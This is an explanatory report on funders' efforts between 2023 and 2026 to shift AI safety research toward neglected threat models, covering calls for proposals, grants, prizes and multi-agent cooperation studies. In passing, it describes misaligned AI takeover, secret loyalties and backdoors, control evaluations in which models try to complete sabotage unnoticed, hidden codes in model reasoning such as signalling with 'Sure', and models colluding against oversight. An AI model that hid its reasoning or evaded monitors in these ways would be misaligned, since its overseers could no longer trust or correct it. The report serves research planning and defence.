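# Funder efforts to shift AI safety research toward neglected threat models

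## Threat models, funders and what it means to rebalance research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI companies do part of this work in-house. Universities and nonprofit institutes do much of the rest, and they depend on funding from foundations, governments and the companies themselves. Between 2023 and 2026, several of these funders tried to influence which dangers researchers study by publishing calls for proposals, offering prizes and setting up new programmes. Some of the money was meant for dangers that few people worked on, such as failures among many interacting AI systems or a small group using AI to seize power.

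People in the field sort such dangers by threat model. A threat model describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which actors or systems take part, what steps they follow and what results. It need not show that the catastrophe is likely. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares threat modelling to planning at NASA, where engineers work through failures plausible enough to deserve precautions. Most threat models also rest on assumptions about the future. Bales describes a future in which disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms make each other worse. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. Other threat models drop both assumptions. A funder who picks a threat model is therefore also choosing what kind of future to prepare for.

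### Four threat models

In the best-known threat model, misaligned AI systems take control. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the usual argument. Companies build systems that can plan over long periods because such systems are valuable. Developers train these systems instead of programming them line by line, and cannot reliably set their goals. A system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests until copies of it do much of the economy's work, and by then people might be unable to take back control.

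Multi-agent risk is harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems, even if each looks safe alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that should compete, as in a market, can collude. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including private information and network effects, in which a small change in one part of a network alters the behaviour of the whole. Aligning every agent with its owner would not remove the danger, because agents whose owners have opposed interests would still come into conflict.

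Power concentration is the danger that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. This could happen even if the AI does exactly what its operators ask. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) lists three routes to such control. The first is that AI replaces the soldiers, officials and judges whom would-be autocrats have always needed, and who could refuse to help. The second is exclusive access to the most capable systems, and the third is AI models that are loyal, openly or secretly, to one person or clique. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, has a very similar list and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

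*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power. The paper argues that societies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence has been so constant that it is easy to overlook. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. These losses reinforce one another, since economic power buys political and cultural influence, which then weakens attempts to protect the human role in the economy. A later critique, *Why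 do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose their influence.

The boundaries between these threat models are unclear. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, suggested that the field might do better without even its most basic distinction, between people who misuse AI and AI that is itself misaligned. Research on secret loyalties is also hard to classify. Longview Philanthropy wants to pay for ways to detect them, as a defence against power concentration. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited work on backdoors, hidden behaviours planted in a model, as a test of methods against misalignment. One project could serve both purposes, so anyone who counts research by threat model has to decide where to put it. Gradual disempowerment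 can also lead to power concentration. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post on power concentration, lists the relative importance of the various routes among the things its author wishes people understood better, since many interventions help with only one.

### The complaint about neglect, and a reply

Many of the newer calls are motivated by the complaint that most of the effort goes to misaligned takeover and little to the other three dangers. Kulveit and colleagues put it slightly differently, saying that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by misaligned systems have together motivated most work on existential risk from AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives rough counts of about 1,000 people who research AI alignment and control, and tens who focus directly on AI-enabled power concentration. *AI-enabled coups*, a post by one of the Forethought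 report's writers that introduced the report, calls the danger comparable in importance to AI takeover "but much more neglected".

Unequal effort may still be right, if the dangers differ in size or in how much research can do about them. 80,000 Hours judges how pressing a problem is by multiplying scale, neglectedness and solvability. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the workforce solves about the same fraction of a problem. The good that one more person does is then roughly proportional to

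scale × solvability ÷ number of people already at work.

With 1,000 people working on misalignment and, say, 40 on power concentration, one more person would do as much good on misalignment as on power concentration only if misalignment's scale times its solvability were 25 times that of power concentration.

Estimates of scale vary too widely to show whether neglected threats deserve a larger share of research. 80,000 Hours reports that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. Advocates of work on neglected dangers also concede that these problems are hard to solve. Hammond and colleagues say multi-agent risk is neglected partly because researchers have not yet made a single advanced agent safe, and making many agents safe is strictly harder.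 Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks that problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most people to keep it in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is so young and badly executed plans could backfire. The doubling rule is also uncertain, because some research yields little until a large body of it exists, in which case the fortieth person may add less than the thousandth.

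Protecting against one danger can also worsen another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the main example: some risks are reasons to tightly control advanced models and the research behind them, while the risk of power concentration is a reason to spread access widely. Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to consider whether their work could worsen other extreme risks, including power-seeking AI. Equal shares are therefore a poor target, but the existing split is also hard to defend, because nobody has estimates good enough to work out the right one.

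### What funders can do

Funders most often use a request for proposals, or "call", which is a public notice that names the topics they want to fund and invites applications. A general call spans many areas of AI safety research, but it still steers research, usually towards what the funder already knows. In its general call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas, starred its favourites and set a high bar for a few others. It said the list leaned towards areas familiar to its grant evaluators, an approach under which a neglected threat model will probably do badly.

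A targeted call covers one threat model or a few related ones. Examples include Longview Philanthropy's call and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 joint venture with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. Applicants compete only with others on the same subject, so a subject can receive money even if its proposals would lose in a wider contest. Calls of either type most directly change which topics researchers study, because a researcher with a working lab can take up a new question quickly. It is less certain that the researcher will stay with it, because the multi-agent grants last one or two years and Longview's initial grants typically last six to 18 months.

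Prizes pay for results rather than plans. Open Philanthropy referred its applicants to SafeBench, the Center for AI Safety's contest for safety benchmarks. On a smaller scale, the Berkman Klein Center's *Student Essay Contest Spring 2026* (2026) invited Harvard students to write about AI's implications for democracy and power, among other topics, with publication as the reward. Prizes can attract outsiders whom a grant committee would not have found. But losing entrants aren't paid for their work, so prizes suit people who already have a salary and a few spare months.

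Longview Philanthropy runs career funding as a separate track, which pays individuals for post-docs, training, relief from teaching duties or a period of transition into work on power concentration. Any effect on published research comes later and depends on whether the person stays in the field.

In regranting, a funder lets other people choose which projects to support. Manifund (2025), a charity, gives each of a group of AI safety experts an independent budget of at least $100,000, from which they can make fast grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early projects. These regrantors can fund people who have not yet thought of applying for a grant. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), one regrantor spent $7,200 in 2023 on five weeks of Rob Long's research into AI consciousness, and a year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

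Seeding a new organisation changes institutions, and its effects plausibly last longest, because an organisation keeps hiring and raising money for its subject after the first grant runs out. Manifund's main example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from regrantors in 2023, later merged with another called Resolution, and won a grant of $160 million. Manifund hand-picked its successes for a fundraising appeal, so they show what a small early grant can do but little about what it usually does. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy both invited proposals for new organisations, though Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them than for other grants.

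### Three tests of rebalancing

In an invented example, funding for work on one threat model rises from $5 million to $15 million over a few years, while funding for all AI safety research rises from $100 million to $1 billion. Work on that threat model triples in absolute terms, but its share of all AI safety work falls from 5% to 1.5% because funding for everything else grows more than tenfold. It would have needed $50 million to keep its share.

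Whether that counts as progress depends on the goal. The absolute amount spent matters most to someone who needs a particular question answered, since the answer costs the same however much others spend on other things. A threat model's share of the total matters more to someone who thinks the field puts its people in the wrong places. Share also matters wherever threat models compete for something that does not grow with the budget, such as a government's attention.

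Neither figure is enough to tell whether a funder's call caused the change. That requires an estimate of additionality, the part of a change that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose the call in the example paid out $10 million. If other funders would have raised the topic's funding to $12 million without the call, it added only $3 million. If the topic's funding would have stayed at $5 million, the call added the full $10 million, and the topic's share would have dropped to about 0.5% without it. A topic's share can therefore fall despite a call that worked well, or rise after one that had no effect.

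Funders consider whether a problem will get attention without them. Manifund describes its early grants to Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as less exciting than some others because other funders had already given Apollo $2 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners expect market forces to deal with some multi-agent problems, and aim their fund at those that would "fall through the gaps".

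Relabelling is the main way a call can look additional when it is not. Researchers describe work they already planned in a funder's terms to win a grant, so the amount and share of research on the funder's topic appear to rise while the research itself stays the same. Any call that asks for a stated link to the funder's concerns leaves some room for this. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations, which a good writer can usually do. Longview Philanthropy guarded against relabelling more. It wanted proposals to address a specific mechanism of extreme power concentration, or a defence against one, rather than neighbouring subjects such as AI safety in general or existing inequality. But it noted that most of its priority areas already had active research communities and that defences did not have to be specific to AI, so a scholar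 of surveillance law could honestly apply with a project that was going ahead anyway.

### Kinds of evidence

The calls for proposals show what research funders wanted, and lists of awards show what they funded. Grant totals can be used to compare funding amounts and shares, but they mostly leave out research that AI companies fund internally. Paper counts include the research those companies publish, but they lag funding by a year or more and depend on how the person counting separates threat models, whose boundaries are blurry. Expert rankings bear on the complaint itself because they record which dangers specialists think deserve more work, regardless of what researchers are currently doing.

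Additionality is the hardest to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the funder. Such comparisons are rare in AI safety but more common in other sciences, where some studies compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

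## Open Philanthropy's broad technical call and other general calls

Open Philanthropy launched its general call for technical AI safety research in February 2025. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over the next five months, with more available if enough good applications came in. Anyone could apply, including researchers who had barely thought about safety before. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent research plans and a budget, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide on these within about two months. It expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million. Small grants could cover access to AI models or computing time, while larger ones could pay for a project of six months to two years, a new university lab or a research organisation. Open Philanthropy described the call as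 partly an experiment to gauge demand, and it encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

Open Philanthropy sorted its 21 research areas into five clusters. It starred the eight areas it most wanted to fund and put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and, ideally, pick a starred one. Work outside the list was also eligible for funding, but the listed areas had priority.

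| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Closest contact with the other three threat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Collusion between AI systems; hidden behaviours that could serve as secret loyalties |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 | Coded messages and silent coordination between models |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | None |
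| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | An invitation to describe a neglected threat model |

### A call built around misalignment

Open Philanthropy explained its choice of areas with two scenarios, both about misalignment. In one, AI agents able to do most of the work of today's office workers arrive within a few years, and businesses, governments and armies give them important roles. The funder acknowledged several risks in this future but was especially interested in AI that accidentally develops goals in conflict with those of its developers and users. In the other, human-level systems could speed up AI research until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many current safety techniques would then probably fail, because they depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart its overseers.

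The same preference shaped areas that could have served other purposes. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, and many papers on them study people who do this deliberately. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, instead prioritised ordinary inputs that accidentally trigger harmful, goal-directed behaviour. It took a similar approach to control evaluations, in which one team designs a system for getting useful work out of AI models while catching sabotage, for instance by having a second model review the first one's code. Another team decides how the untrustworthy models behave and tries to complete a harmful side task before the first team shuts them down. These evaluations can also represent an outsider who has tampered with a model, but Open Philanthropy was most interested in models that turn against their developers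 of their own accord. Robust unlearning, which might remove the virology knowledge that a bioweapons maker needs from a model, got no star.

Three areas touch on multi-agent risk. Some control evaluations test whether AI systems could collude against human oversight. The area on encoded reasoning covers hidden meaning in messages between models and in the notes a model writes to itself while working through a problem. For example, a model could store the result of a calculation by opening a sentence with "Sure" or "Alright". The area on hiding dangerous behaviour includes tests of whether separate models can settle on the same choice without communicating, which would help them time sabotage.

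All three areas address the worry that AI systems will conspire against the people in charge of them. The call had no area for the coordination failures and conflicts between agents that Hammond and colleagues also describe. A project on coded messages could still help people who study those problems, since two models might exchange such messages even if each looked safe when tested alone.

None of the 21 areas is about power concentration. The nearest is the starred area on backdoors, which are planted behaviours and could include a secret loyalty. Its rules happen to suit research on secret loyalties. Open Philanthropy assumes an attacker with complete access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which an insider at an AI company might well have. It also prefers backdoors triggered by a type of situation to those triggered by a simple phrase, and a model loyal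 to one politician would presumably need to recognise situations. But Open Philanthropy said it was funding the work because of misalignment and the poisoning of models by attackers.

The call covered gradual disempowerment even less. The first of the funder's two scenarios starts much like Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, with AI taking over office work and gaining influence in the economy and government. In Open Philanthropy's version, the harm comes from AI with the wrong goals, so research that corrected those goals would prevent it, but not the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

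For a researcher who wanted to study these dangers under the call, the most obvious area to apply under was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". Its example projects included identifying and discussing a neglected threat model that leads to existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy marked this area with a dagger for two reasons. It thought that conceptual work had long attracted more interest than its tractability justified, and that the funder's own staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also wanted applicants to know the existing debates well and to have a record of clear writing on complex topics, which favoured people already in the field.

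The second reason is fair, because a funder that cannot judge a subject may waste money on it. But choosing subjects this way also tends to keep research where it already is, because evaluators learn to judge subjects by funding them and then keep funding those subjects. Open Philanthropy did not claim that its list showed the most important directions. The call was meant to expand research on misalignment, and moving effort towards other threat models was at most a marginal aim.

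### New methods for an old threat model

The case that the call broadened research within misalignment is stronger. In interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, the most popular tool at the time was the sparse autoencoder. This small neural network breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The tool makes mistakes that seem to matter, and it may miss features that are active most of the time or that the model represents in a more complicated way than the tool is designed to capture.

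Open Philanthropy asked applicants in this area to say which limitation of the method they would tackle. All else equal, it preferred substantial departures from the method to small improvements, to avoid too much focus on a small part of the research landscape. It suggested, for example, taking apart the model's weights instead of its activations. This was rebalancing in the strict sense, but between methods within the same threat model.

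The area on encoded reasoning had a similar purpose. There are several ways a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, and Open Philanthropy thought most researchers had neglected the one in which the text carries a hidden code. It limited this area to hidden codes because it considered them more dangerous than the other problems and easier to fix.

In other areas, Open Philanthropy sought replacements for standard techniques. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model to respond properly to them. The training often fails to carry over to new kinds of input, and it can make the model less capable. One alternative is to disturb the model's internal activity until it misbehaves and train against that, so developers don't have to find an input that causes the misbehaviour. Another starred area covered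 behaviour too rare to turn up in any practical number of tests. A system that millions of people use might still produce it, so Open Philanthropy wanted methods that estimate its probability from the structure of the model's internal activity.

However, Open Philanthropy gave half its stars to adversarial machine learning and none to the search for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. Two of the three daggers went to new kinds of model designed to be easier to understand and to entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, probably the areas furthest from existing practice. For the new alignment approaches, Open Philanthropy was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months so that applicants could work out a full proposal before asking for more money.

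### From $46 million to $157 million

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The average grant was therefore below $800,000.

The letter says the call contributed to this growth but doesn't say how much of the money went through it. The $111 million increase is almost three times the $40 million originally planned for the call, so either the call far exceeded its budget or much of the growth came through other grants. The CEO also wrote that the technical team had recovered from a slow start, which suggests 2024 was a low base for comparison.

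Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025, more capable AI models had made safety experiments more tractable. In its view, the field no longer lacked useful research paradigms and was now limited mainly by money and talent. The team therefore published a detailed list of what it wanted and changed its approval process to make grants faster.

This reasoning supports spending more on subjects where researchers already know what to do. It applies less well to gradual disempowerment, for which there is still no plan, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. A neglected threat model that received any of the technical budget in 2024 would have needed about 3.4 times as much in 2025 to keep its share.

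It is hard to tell whether any threat model kept its share, because the letter does not break down the $157 million by research area. Individual grant records may not help much. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call. The entry mentions the call but none of its 21 research areas. Someone could still classify each grant from its description, but a grant like this one might cover several areas.

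The total is also weak evidence of how much research the call added. Coefficient Giving certainly spent more, and the easy first step of its application probably drew in some people who would not otherwise have applied. Other applicants would have done similar work with money from elsewhere. The stated criteria make it likely that most of the extra money went to work on misalignment, however it was divided among methods.

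### Other general calls and their assumptions

An earlier call tied applicants more tightly to a single threat model. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022, concerned AI systems that acquire the wrong objectives and pursue power until people lose most or all influence over the future. It had only four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks
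- improving the human feedback that developers use to train models
- interpretability
- making models truthful and honest

Applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over two years. They had to explain how success would help prevent this kind of takeover or the training failures that might lead to one, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically. Three years later, it was less strict about this and would fund many more methods, but it was still concerned with much the same catastrophe.

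In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking. Entrants could write about the probability that human-level AI would arrive by 2043, or assume that it would arrive by 2070 and estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by loss of control over it. One of the six winning essays argued that there was less than a 1% chance that AI systems would, by default, hide misaligned goals during training, so the judges were clearly willing to reward doubts about the main threat model. The contest was less open to different threat models, because the question about loss of control excluded cases such as a dictator whose AI obeys every order, and gradual disempowerment fit it only awkwardly.

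In December 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme based on the assumption that people will one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. It offered university labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million each for work on topics including interpretability and ways of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. An AI company will need to control its own products, so it has more reason to fund such work than to fund research on whether a company like itself could become too powerful.

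The AI Safety Fund drew on a wider group of backers but concentrated on testing existing models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund supported only research on versions of advanced models already in use. That rule works for measuring whether a current chatbot can help an attacker, but it suits research on gradual disempowerment poorly, because the harm would come from changes in whole institutions over many years.

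The fund's four later calls, from late 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so they were largely about misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Most of the project titles concern biological or cyber risks. One grant went to Apollo Research for ways to detect AI agents that secretly scheme against their users or developers. Two others were for multi-agent work, although none of the four calls was devoted to it. The Institute for Decentralized AI proposed a method of overseeing networks of agents, and the University of Toronto planned to study how agents punish one another for breaking rules.

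Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, at first funded a similar proportion of multi-agent projects. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on the safety properties of AI systems and methods for testing them. The programme's main page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, also lists 27 projects under the heading of understanding safety, and five of them have "multi-agent" or "multiagent" in their titles. Their topics include privacy in multi-agent systems and the use of game theory to make groups of agents safe, though at least one may use several agents only to build tests. A second list has 20 projects on models that use extra computation to reason before they answer, and none has either term in its title.

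Schmidt Sciences' research agenda now includes the risks of interacting AI systems, alongside forecasting misalignment, improving measurement and overseeing superhuman AI. In a 2026 call for the same programme, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million over one to three years.

These lists suggest that a general call can support neglected work when researchers already have methods for studying it. Computer scientists and economists studied interacting agents long before language models existed, so they can write a conventional grant proposal on the subject. None of the titles from the AI Safety Fund or Schmidt Sciences is recognisably about power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Titles are a rough guide, and a project on agents can win a grant because agents are fashionable, but multi-agent risk is clearly better represented than the other two topics.

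### The governance call and the search for gaps

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are partly political problems, so their absence from a call for machine-learning research is unsurprising. They fit more naturally in governance research, which deals with laws, public institutions and company policies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six subject areas, including strategic analysis and threat modelling. This area had no warning like the dagger. The funder's examples of catastrophe were misuse by malicious people and loss of control over AI, but it would consider any danger on a sufficiently large scale. A study of AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment could therefore have qualified.

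The rules favoured established groups. Coefficient Giving preferred research leaders with a good record who worked at or with an established institution, although it would consider others, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. A first grant was typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. These precautions are sensible for grants of that size, but a threat model that only a few dozen people study has few institutions and few researchers with long records.

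Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely but closed it on January 25, 2026, so that staff could spend less time on it and more on identifying and filling important gaps. It still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow that year. It thought it would probably issue more governance calls but had not decided when.

In a recruitment post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team had argued that most activities that could improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. A call cannot solve this problem by itself, even with a larger budget, because funders can choose only among the proposals they receive, and people with the right skills may not have thought of the projects that are missing.

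The post's remedy is "active grantmaking". Staff first identify a project or organisation that would fill a gap, then look for a suitable founder and try to persuade that person to take the money, adjusting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. This takes much more staff time than judging applications and renewals, so the team was hiring recruiters to help find founders.

Across its AI work, Coefficient Giving sees a trade-off between creating new organisations and giving more to existing ones. Creating an organisation takes far more labour per dollar at first, but the organisation may later be able to use much larger sums. The CEO wrote that many of the funder's best grants had required staff to recruit a founder or effectively build the organisation first. He accepted that this approach might keep AI giving from rising dramatically in 2026. He also warned that a funder with its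 own strategy may start to treat grantees almost as subcontractors and ignore what they know. Active grantmaking can reach subjects that attract no applications, but only if the funder's staff notice those subjects and think them important.

Not all of Coefficient Giving's teams work this way. In *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS, a research training programme, describes a placement with the technical team that includes processing incoming proposals and drafting part of a future call.

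The gaps listed in the governance team's post are mostly missing kinds of work, and few of them belong to a single threat model. They include:

- policy work in important countries that funders have overlooked
- better specifications of how AI models should behave
- software that protects models from theft
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- technology for verifying international treaties

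Several of these would help against more than one danger. For example, protection from theft could keep a model away from a criminal group, and monitoring tools might reveal failures among interacting agents. The post says there are many more gaps, but none of its examples is specifically about multi-agent risk, power concentration or gradual disempowerment.

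## Calls for research on many interacting AI systems

Multi-agent risk has had a specialist funder since 2021, when the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The charity supports research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the foundation's announcement of a 2024 competition, defines this as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many settings and with many partners.

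This purpose is wider than reducing multi-agent risk, because it includes AI that helps people reach agreements with one another. Some of the skills involved can also do harm, since an agent that understands others well can deceive them more easily, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore looks for research that advances the beneficial skills faster than the harmful ones. It considers a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, much as 80,000 Hours does for whole problems, but it judges neglectedness by whether the work would probably happen anyway, which is a test of additionality.

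### Early labs and open calls

The foundation funded new labs before it was ready to accept applications. In 2021 it gave Vincent Conitzer $500,000 to start the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld propose extending game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the players it usually describes. For example, people can copy an AI agent or inspect its code, so a partner might be able to check in advance whether it will keep an agreement. Another early grant paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford.

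The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants up to the end of 2024 and added five in July 2025, when four more were still unpublished. These 17 grants total roughly $3.7 million, about a quarter of the founding commitment.

| Recipient | Years | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | 2021–25 | $500,000 | Game theory for advanced AI agents |
| Oxford | 2021–23 | £166,370 | Machine learning with several agents |
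| MIT | 2023–24 | $134,175 | The Melting Pot contest |
| University College London | 2023 | £10,000 | Guiding how opponents learn |
| Cornell | 2023–25 | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Bonn | 2023–25 | €172,000 | Spontaneous cooperation in large groups |
| Washington and Berkeley | 2023–25 | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Harvard | 2024 | $140,000 | Commitments by one agent that encourage others to cooperate |
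| Harvard | 2024–25 | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of many people |
| Stanford | 2024–25 | $500,000 | How people judge whether agents help or hinder each other |
| New York University | 2024–25 | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new partners |
| Michigan | 2024–26 | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
| Washington | 2024–26 | $293,574 | How self-interested agents develop norms |
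| Harvard | 2024–27 | $213,707 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2025–26 | £74,344 | How training can instil goals such as spite |
| Uppsala | 2025–26 | SEK 639,830 | Measuring AI's capacity for coercion |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 2025 | SEK 373,000 | Dangers of agent interaction for international peace |

Language models became more prominent in the later grants, and the two Swedish awards extended the programme to international security. A few projects, such as the one on humanitarian negotiators, are about how AI can help people cooperate and have little to do with harm caused by agents.

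In 2024, its first year of regular open calls, the Cooperative AI Foundation held four application rounds and funded only three proposals, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. The grants came to about £660,000, less than half of what it had budgeted. Most proposals were out of scope, and the foundation accepted none without conditions or revisions. Several researchers whose rejected proposals had shown promise never resubmitted them, despite encouragement and feedback.

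The foundation mainly blamed its own explanation of what it wanted. A shortage of qualified researchers could have produced much the same result.

For 2025 the foundation replaced its deliberately broad description of the subject with a list of specific areas. It prioritized evaluating the capabilities (what agents can do) and propensities (what they tend to do) that matter for cooperation. For instance, an agent might be able to keep a promise but usually break it when it would benefit from doing so. Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages. The foundation invited only the best applicants to submit a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers. A new track for early-career researchers offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months.

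The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also excluded work on aligning one AI agent with one person, and projects in which all agents share the same goal were unlikely to score well. These criteria make it harder to qualify by giving a standard alignment project a new introduction. The foundation expected to turn down research with commercially valuable results, since such research could attract other money, but it acknowledged that it often struggles to judge whether work would happen without its support.

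### Mechanisms for selfish agents

One of the foundation's PhD fellows, Emanuel Tewolde of Carnegie Mellon, studies how the designer of a shared platform can get AI agents to cooperate without changing their goals. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes CoopEval, an experiment that compares four ways of doing this:

- Repetition lets the same agents meet many times, so each has a reason to protect the relationship.
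- Reputation gives agents new partners who can see how they behaved before.
- Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party, which can act according to who else has done so.
- Contracting lets agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can give agents a reason to cooperate. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 3, a lone defector ends up with 2 and its partner with 3, while two defectors' payments cancel out. Each agent then earns 3 by cooperating, whatever the other does, and at most 2 by defecting.

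Tewolde and his collaborators proved that all four mechanisms can work in theory. If every player strictly prefers some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, each mechanism lets the players reach that outcome through strategies that remain stable at every stage of the game. The theorem does not guarantee that a language model will find those strategies.

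To test this, the researchers had six language models play one another in five games, most of them social dilemmas, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They rescaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone gets the cooperative outcome. The average was 0.072 without any mechanism. Contracting raised it to 0.801, mediation to 0.695 and repetition to 0.587. Reputation raised it to 0.321 when agents saw a partner's recent history, but only to 0.227 when they also saw the histories of that partner's former partners. The extra information may have confused the agents.

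The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful models become more common. Without a mechanism, cooperation almost disappeared, but with repetition, mediation or contracting, the score rose to at least 0.99. This matters for multi-agent risk because companies are likely to copy the agents that earn the most. However, the researchers tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, in simple games. Tewolde also warns that a mechanism that supports useful cooperation might support collusion. For example, sellers' agents could use contracts to keep prices high.

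Researchers in a related study tested whether an agent cooperates more readily with a partner it believes thinks as it does. They gave each language model a score for its similarity to the other player. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or was random. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others, so anyone able to supply false scores might be able to exploit them.

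It is unclear how much of this work depended on the fellowship. Tewolde developed the research agenda with Conitzer, whose lab the foundation had helped start, and might have pursued it without the fellowship. If so, the 2021 grant probably contributed more than the later one.

### Prizes for cooperative agents

The foundation's grant to MIT paid for a 2023 contest at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. Entrants trained agents for Melting Pot, a set of simulated games that require skills such as bargaining and coordination, and competed for $10,000 in prizes. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, and according to the *Melting Pot Contest* paper, several beat established baselines.

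The Concordia contest followed at NeurIPS 2024, this time with agents based on language models. Entrants wrote code around a model, which could, for example, give the model a memory or do calculations, but they did not choose or train the model itself. The organisers ran every entry on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2. This kept teams with more money from winning by using a better model.

The agents played through five kinds of text-based situation. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone gets higher wages, but each worker can earn money by staying on the job while others strike. The organisers tested each agent both as part of a majority and as a lone newcomer among other agents. They kept the final scenarios secret so that entrants could not tailor their agents to them.

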